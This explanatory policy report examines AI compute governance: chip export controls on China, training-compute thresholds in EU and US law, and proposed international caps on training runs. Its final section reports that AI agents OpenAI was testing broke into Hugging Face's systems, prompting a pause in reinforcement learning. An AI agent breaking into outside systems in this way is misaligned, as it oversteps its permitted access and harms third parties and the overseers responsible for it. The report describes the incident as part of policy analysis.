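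V3's efficiency was also less surprising than the reaction to it suggested. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. That reduction is slightly less than the threefold a year given by a widely used older estimate of general algorithmic progress. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so the true gain was larger, but probably still within the range of published estimates. DeepSeek worked very well within its limits, but it is much less clear that the limits made algorithms improve faster than they otherwise would have.

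### Did the controls slow China, make it efficient, or leak?

If the controls slowed China, Chinese companies should have less compute than they would have had without them. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China had kept about 22 per cent of the world's AI compute, instead of the 10 to 14 per cent in the broader counts, it would have 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as it does. Worldwide compute grows by that factor in five to eight months.

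That is probably too high, because Chinese companies also have less money. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that capital spending in 2026 will be about $764 billion for the five largest American cloud and internet companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones. McGuire answers that Chinese companies spend little because they cannot get chips, which is surely partly right. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

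If the controls instead pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient, they should get more capability out of each chip than American developers do, and at first sight they do. The Institute for Progress calculates that the roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of 13 months, twice the actual lead. This figure is plausible because it implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the 15-fold that comes from fivefold growth in training compute and threefold algorithmic progress.

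But the institute attributes the missing half to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted such efforts by Chinese developers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. If the institute is right, much of the apparent efficiency depends on access to better American models, so it could help China follow closely but not take the lead. In testimony to Congress, Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency to a shortage of capital as well as compute, so export controls could account for only part of it.

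There is good evidence that many Chinese developers trained their best models on chips they could not legally import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in the weights of six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled such chips. By Zakaria's count, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's compute. We can therefore learn little from the record since 2022 about what controls without these gaps would have done.

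The November 2026 restriction on rented chips should provide a better test. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule that month, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all foreign compute. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which complicates the comparison, but Chan gave Lin a way to separate the two effects. Distillation mostly helps with the later stages of training, so blocking it should slow the smaller updates between major releases. Losing rented chips should delay the large initial training runs that major releases depend on.

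So far, the controls seem to have delayed China's growth in compute by several months, and leaks and distillation have hidden part of the effect on its models. The evidence for a lasting gain in efficiency is weaker.

### How large a jump the H200 could have caused

McGuire calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029, a boost of two to three years. But he compared the imports only with Chinese chip production. Chinese developers also had chips they had imported earlier, smuggled in or rented, so their total compute would have grown by a much smaller proportion than his comparison suggests.

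An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would add three million H100 equivalents. Adding these to the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's count would multiply the stock by 2.07. At China's reported growth of 2.46-fold a year, that increase would take 0.81 years (ln 2.07 ÷ ln 2.46), or just under ten months. The table shows the same calculation for other quantities, using both ChinaTalk's total and the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million as starting points.

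| Chips added | H100 equivalents | Months of growth from 2.8 million | Months of growth from 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million B30As | 5.1 million | 14 | 10 |
| 3 million H200s | 3 million | 10 | 7 |
| 75,000 H200s for each of ten companies | 750,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 600,000 H200s | 600,000 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 H200s for each of ten companies | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The B30A row counts each chip as 1.7 H100s, based on TPP. All the rows assume that imports would add to Chinese production rather than replace it. The Institute for Progress argued that this would hold for the B30A because Huawei cannot meet demand and Beijing would reserve customers for Huawei anyway.

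The extra chips would have advanced Chinese models by fewer months than they advanced China's stock of chips, because normal progress in models also comes from better algorithms. If a 16-fold advantage in compute puts a developer ahead by 13 months, a doubling does so by a little over three months. Three million H200s would then have brought Chinese models forward by two to three and a half months, up to about half of their present lag.

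The jump could have been larger for a single training run. McGuire divides the three million chips equally among four companies and assumes that each puts its 750,000 at one site. Each site would have half the computing power of Colossus 2 and about seven times that of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would take more than a year to grow sevenfold.

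### What followed the approval

The January 2026 rule itself made it almost impossible to sell three million H200s to China. For sales that large, its volume condition would have required American customers to take six million H200s, slightly more than all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in the year. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, licences also reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, so together they could have bought at most 750,000 under that limit.

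They got far fewer. In July, US officials still called the exports minimal. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if all ten approved companies had received that many, the chips would have added about two weeks' worth of normal growth.

Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the three months to late October, all from the chip family that includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports, compared with 20 to 25 per cent before the controls. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the money would buy 80,000 H200s. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. They would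 cost $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales in that quarter, and it is unclear who had paid for them. If that many exist and Beijing let them all in, China would gain about two months of growth in computing power at once.

Beijing's restrictions were only part of the reason so little happened. Nvidia had cut H200 production to make room for Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, and Chinese companies could rent those better chips abroad. Even large shipments of H200s to China would have changed little worldwide, because Nvidia would have had to make them with factory capacity that other customers were already waiting for.

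## Training-compute thresholds in law

Export controls determine who may buy chips, while other laws impose duties on AI developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP. Under these laws, a developer must report the run, test the model for dangers or publish its safety plans. None of them forbids a larger run, but several of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would.

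Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what lawmakers care about. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, whereas it can test capabilities only once the model exists.

### Measuring a run

The formula in the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) wrote for the EU's AI Act multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually reach (called utilisation) and the running time in seconds. For a cluster of 100,000 good chips from 2023:

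1. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could together perform 10²⁰.
2. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform 4 × 10¹⁹.
3. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
4. The run therefore uses 4 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ within three days, and the 10²⁶ used in American laws on day 29.

A second method estimates compute from the number of weights and the amount of training text, without information about chips. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A German trade article, *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, attributes the same figure to Austria's regulator. This calculation works only for models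 that use all their weights on every token. DeepSeek's V3 uses only a small share of its weights at a time, so counting all of them would inflate its total 18-fold, from a third of the EU threshold to six times it.

Utilisation is easy to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), which describes models made by training existing ones further, uses the Commission's formula to estimate that the added training of its larger model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation throughout, instead of using measured values, would have given less than half that figure. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so the lower figure would not have been accurate enough.

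A regulator must also decide which operations count. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that a developer distils into a smaller one. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, whereas US export rules give the 16-bit operation twice the weight.

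### The American reporting order, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American threshold (Federal Register, 2023). Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training run, its security, who held the weights and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

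The order also required anyone who acquired a cluster in one data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that size would need 100,000 chips of the kind in the example, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The order told officials to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented such a cluster for a run above the threshold.

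BIS surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that virtually no model then in use had needed that much compute.

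The system never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. The overhang argument predicts a jump in AI progress when a restriction on computing power ends abruptly, but here no unused computing power had built up, because companies had been free to buy chips and train on them throughout.

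Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, officials identify "covered frontier models" through a classified test of their cyber abilities rather than by compute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may then volunteer to let the government examine a model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The research service warns of gaps if major developers decline or if the criteria are too narrow.

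### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable or influential. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

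The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the notice can arrive before the model is trained. The notice must give the expected FLOP to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The developer can start training without waiting for an answer.

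The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers or require them to withdraw a model from the market. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 delayed other parts of the law but left these duties unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In October the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures. Being questioned does not mean that a company has broken the law.

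### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

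New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 also uses training compute to determine which developers it covers.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
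| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; clusters of 10²⁰ a second | Report training plans, security and test results | None specified | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed BIS rule | Same | Report every quarter, six months ahead | None specified | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
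| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; some duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |

### How a fixed number ages

In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about half the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, one of the best models of the time. Less than two years later, Grok 4 used fifty times the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the threshold is fixed while the compute used in the largest runs doubles about every six months.

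Cheaper chips also let more developers cross the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours on a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 per cent a year, the same run will cost about $4 million in three years, which a small company or a well-funded university could pay.

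Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they make models below the threshold more capable. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the end of 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. DeepSeek V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, yet its training compute was a third of the EU threshold.

How a legislature should update the threshold depends on whether it wants to monitor only the leading developers or everyone who can build a model once considered dangerous. It would have to raise the threshold fivefold a year, to about 10²⁷ after three years, to keep covering only the few largest runs, but lower it threefold a year to keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4. After three years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

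A company can get better results from a finished model without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each problem or having many copies check one another's answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference.

Reusing existing models creates another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use up to that amount, which is more than the EU threshold, to train the model further and leave the formal duties with Meta. Distillation creates a gap too, because the parent model's training compute does not count towards the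 smaller model's total.

### Proposals to update or replace the thresholds

Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. A higher threshold would relieve smaller developers, but it would leave a model like V3 even further below the line. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the number when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the law gives no formula or timetable. The threshold was still 10²⁵ after the amendments of July 2026. The Commission also said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it could add further thresholds.

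A California agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The law's $500 million revenue test already shifts some duties from particular models to large companies, which makes those duties harder to avoid by splitting up a training run. But a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still fall below the revenue threshold.

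Testing what a model can do, as Trump's order does, avoids relying on compute thresholds that go out of date, but the tests come after training. A sensible law would use compute to determine which developers must give early notice, and test results to determine what else they must do. The EU Act partly works this way, since the Commission can add models to the list or accept a developer's reasons for taking one off.

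### Whether developers stay just below the line

If developers were avoiding the thresholds, many training runs would fall just below them, at about 9 × 10²⁴ or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and few would fall just above. The few runs with usable estimates show no such pattern. DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the EU threshold, Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold, and Grok 4 used fifty times. DeepSeek's small cluster easily explains the size of V3's training run.

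That is far too few runs to rule out avoidance. Better data would be hard to get because most leading developers do not publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1 times a threshold. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ and still be within the Commission's margin of error.

The largest developers would gain little by staying below the thresholds. BIS expected its reporting system to take 5,000 hours of work a year across all new respondents. If 15 companies took part, that would be about eight weeks of one person's time per company, and no company would give up a better model to save that much work. The European duties are heavier, so a small company planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well trim it to stay below the 10²⁵ threshold. But the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 1.2 in about six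 weeks, so trimming would barely affect progress.

A developer that stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP for years would build up a backlog, but its competitors would overtake it. Reporting thresholds therefore probably have almost no direct effect on how lumpy progress is. Their indirect effect could be larger, because governments could use the reports to anticipate a jump.

### What a government could see before a jump

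The two systems for advance notice have different weaknesses. Under the BIS proposal, a report due on 15 April would have listed every large run planned up to 15 October, which could give officials months to prepare. But if a company decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run at once, the run would finish on 15 July, the day the next report was due, and the answers to BIS's questions could arrive a month later. Under the EU's two-week deadline, officials would learn of this run near its start, provided the company meant to sell the model in Europe. *Beyond Training* notes that the Act has exceptions for models that developers use only internally.

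Reports on clusters would be more useful for measuring overhang, because they show what a company could train as well as what it plans to train. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 1.5 million H100 equivalents of Colossus 2 could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest reported run were still the size of Grok 4, officials would know that one company could train a model with nine times that compute without buying more chips. The real margin might be smaller, because some chips would be unsuitable for such a run or already in use.

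Biden's order and the BIS proposal asked for this information. The EU's notices cover training runs, and California's law relies mostly on documents that developers produce at release or afterwards. Officials can still spot the biggest clusters from outside, but they can't see how much of that capacity a company plans to move from serving customers to training.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and suggests using thresholds to require audits before a training run starts. It also raises the possibility of making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in such a system. That condition would turn a reporting rule into a limit on compute, at least for companies that refused to take part.

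All of these systems depend on developers reporting their compute truthfully, and Ansari finds that none of the existing regimes has an independent technical way to check those reports. Cloud companies already record how many hours customers use their chips, and in one set of experiments software identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested that software against customers trying to disguise their work, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to report on it. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

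Even perfect reports would miss a jump that came from better algorithms, because the FLOP figure in the developer's notice would look entirely ordinary.

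## Proposed caps on training compute

Reporting laws leave developers free to train models as large as they like. Some researchers instead want an international ban on training runs above a set size. Critics expect this kind of pause to end in a jump. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the most detailed draft of such a treaty. Scher and colleagues also included limits on chips and research because they expected AI to keep improving if only training were capped.

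### The MIRI draft

The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek used more than three times the main limit to train V3, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, and because they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect.

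Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility known to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The 16-chip threshold fits the FLOP limits. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unregistered cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

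The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council. Other countries could join the council later, and every member would have a veto. For each training run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site, approve it in writing and check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training across scattered sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Research matters because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 3.7 × 10²² after three years. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could then train it in 27 days instead of two years.

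The restrictions would last until building superintelligence no longer looked catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting them, but suggest that alignment researchers should first have years of demonstrated success and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. An internationally monitored project might then continue development.

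### What could still accumulate under the treaty

The treaty tries to bring every growth factor in the backlog formula close to 1. Its research limits hold back progress in algorithms and chip quality. The council may also limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, expressly so that no country can leave the treaty with enough spare capacity to build superintelligence quickly.

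That production limit is optional, however, and needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so a government that hoped to benefit from a later breakout could block it. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down production and destroying the existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI, because they think inspectors can keep track of the chips.

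Even with no further growth, the ban would start with a large overhang. In 90 days, Colossus 2 could perform 4,700 times as many operations as the ceiling allows. Most of that gap would contribute little to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because using it would only reproduce models that people already had. Over the same 90 days, Colossus 2 could perform only about nine times as many operations as Grok 4's training run used.

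The treaty could also end suddenly. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They would already have data centres, though perhaps not ones ready for training. Inspectors could require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for inference but make large training runs impractical. A country that left would then have to rewire its data centres before starting a large training run, giving others a little time to react.

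### One international laboratory, or limits inside the chips

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give a single international body the exclusive right to train advanced AI during the ban. Everyone else would face the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4's training compute. Cloud companies would enforce the ceiling, and member states would control exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them.

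MAGIC's researchers would look for designs they could prove safe, starting with models about as capable as GPT-4. They would then slowly build more capable models, stopping whenever they could not prove safety. Some people would therefore always have recent experience training advanced models, and capability could rise gradually, with no single date on which every company resumed training.

Hausenloy and colleagues also describe how MAGIC itself might cause a jump. Its researchers could find ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and if those methods leaked, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make them much more capable. They propose vetting all research before sharing it, even with member countries. Vetting would keep unshared methods secret but wouldn't stop them from accumulating, so a leak would become more valuable as MAGIC made progress.

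*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "pause button" into the hardware. Each chip would stop after a set number of operations until a regulator issued a new licence. Changes to firmware, the software built into a chip, could add this limit to existing chips within about a year, but skilled attackers might get round it. Sealed modules that count operations securely would be harder to defeat but need several more years of research. A developer could also split one big run into many small ones that each stayed within the limit.

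For these reasons the plan adds a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers and national production quotas, modelled partly on those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. The quotas would directly limit how many chips could accumulate. A regulator could also use the licences to lift the cap gradually, by issuing slightly larger budgets each month. The plan does not restrict research on algorithms. Instead, a panel of experts would revise the ceiling when tests showed that developers could reach the same capability with less compute.

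| | Scher and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC | Left to regulators |
| Chip supply | Tracking, with optional production limits | Export controls and a directory of chips | Tracking and production quotas |
| Research on algorithms | Restricted | Advanced work only inside MAGIC | Unrestricted |
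| Changes to the ceiling | By the treaty's technical body, subject to veto | Lower as algorithms improve | By an expert panel |

### How much compute new methods need

How often regulators would have to lower a cap depends on how well researchers can invent new methods under it. Peter Barnett of MIRI tries to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in pretraining (the large initial stage of training) for two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also worked out the combined speed of the chips used.

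Many of the innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments behind the transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used hardly any computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of those nine needed thousands of chips for a short time, to test ways of dividing work among the chips.

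Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. He tried limiting total operations to the amount OpenAI used for its 2019 model GPT-2, and separately limiting hardware to eight H100s. Either limit would have blocked only about half of the innovations. He concluded from this that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

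The ceilings in the treaty proposals are much looser than that. The innovation on his list that needed the most compute, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP across all its experiments. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have blocked none of the 36 innovations. Two thirds of them used less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which the MIRI treaty would not require approval, but at least seven of those needed more hardware than an unregistered cluster could have.

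This may change as research requires more computation. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might start to slow research.

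The study's gaps skew its results in different directions. Published papers leave out failed attempts and many later checks on larger models, so the research used more compute than they report. But researchers who were short of compute would probably waste less of it, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments sooner. The list also omits methods that companies keep secret and everything developers do after pretraining.

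If inventing new methods takes little compute, more of them can accumulate while a cap limits their use, especially those that, like the transformer, help most in large training runs.

Lowering the ceiling adds to the overhang. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and regulators cut the ceiling threefold a year to hold capability steady. After three years the ceiling has fallen from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. If a government then repeals it, a developer that returns to 10²⁴ FLOP gets 27 times the effective compute of the largest legal run, before counting any new chips. Under a fixed ceiling, the public would have seen those improvements year by year. Lowering the ceiling therefore makes the ban safer while it lasts, but it also makes a sudden repeal more dangerous. This is a strong argument for MIRI's research limits, because regulators don't have to keep lowering the ceiling if algorithms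 stop improving.

### Hidden chips, lost benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Small sites would matter a lot if developers could train one model across many of them. For example, 625 hidden clusters of 16 H100s contain 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day if they worked together without losing efficiency. Training across sites would lose some efficiency, but less than it once did. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models of comparable quality.

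In response, MIRI proposes to restrict research on distributed training, limit the memory of unregistered clusters, and rely on inspections, informers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. A government could plausibly keep in touch with that many, but showing a rival that none of them worked on a secret state project would be much harder.

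Scher and colleagues concede that, under the treaty, people would lose the benefits of better AI, companies and investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They reply that people could keep using today's models, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Readers will be persuaded only if they accept that the risk is about that high and that the treaty would greatly reduce it. Letting people keep using today's models makes the ban easier to accept, but it also keeps money flowing to chipmakers, which makes the optional limit on chip production more important.

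Governments could also abuse the control that a treaty would give them over data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by giving officials narrow powers and sharing control between countries. The treaty is the smaller risk if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the treaty would give governments these powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

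The problem is sharper for MAGIC, because it would both own the most advanced AI and police everyone else's. Hausenloy and colleagues would open membership to all countries, share the benefits among them, and perhaps divide the work among fewer than ten laboratories. But they admit that security might require keeping many members out of the most sensitive research. MIRI's treaty could face the same problem later, since one suggested condition for lifting its ban is an internationally monitored development project.

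### Stockpiling and the closing window

Governments that don't want a cap today might want one later, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how a cap could stop being workable by then. It builds on the MIRI draft, so it is not an independent check on that draft. It groups the dangers into hardware that nobody can track, compute thresholds that stop working, dangerous models that already exist, and politics.

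He considers many of the political obstacles reversible but thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to undo. The published estimates he cites for the rate of that progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the highest rate, one year of progress would cut the time 16 H100s need to train a given model from two years to 12 days. If AI systems learn to do the research, interviews with human researchers will no longer reveal much about it.

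A dangerous model would be hard to take back because the weights of the best open-weight models, at about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Running a finished model takes few chips, so inspectors would also have to monitor small clusters and what people use them for. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, even though they may not know how close anyone is to doing so.

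Expecting a ban may itself make the overhang larger. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips beforehand to keep unmonitored computing power after it takes effect. They might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Similarly, Huawei stockpiled memory before the American restrictions of December 2024, and the nuclear powers hurried to finish tests before the moratorium of 1958.

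Hiding even a small share of the world's chips would matter. One per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents is 200,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 in about 72 days. Long negotiations would make this worse, because at its recent rate the world's stock would grow elevenfold in two years, and 1 per cent of it would be eleven times as many chips. Scher and colleagues discuss registering the biggest sites first and smaller ones later, but acknowledge that this would give states more chances to hide chips.

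Barnett recommends starting with measures that don't stop anyone from training. Governments could trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They could also limit chipmaking equipment to a few countries and pay for research on how to tell training from inference. Registering chips before anyone negotiates a ban would make stockpiling harder during the negotiations, when it would be most tempting.

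### What governments have accepted so far

In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Existing laws based on compute thresholds require only reports and safety measures, and the concessions the two countries exchanged in November 2025 were about trade.

Barnett suggests that the American and Chinese governments begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their newest AI systems can do. He doesn't think their rivalry rules out going further, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But the two countries could not hold back AI for long on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would probably catch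 up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause.

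## The slowdowns of 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to cap training runs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training for days or weeks. These stoppages are the closest anyone has come to testing a pause on the most advanced AI, but they are a weak test because the companies chose what to stop, kept most other work going and restarted when they were satisfied.

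### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning has a model practise tasks and adjusts its weights so that it scores higher. These tasks often involve running programs, so a capable model can do damage long before its release.

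OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down. Early tests suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, so the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and customer product work continued.

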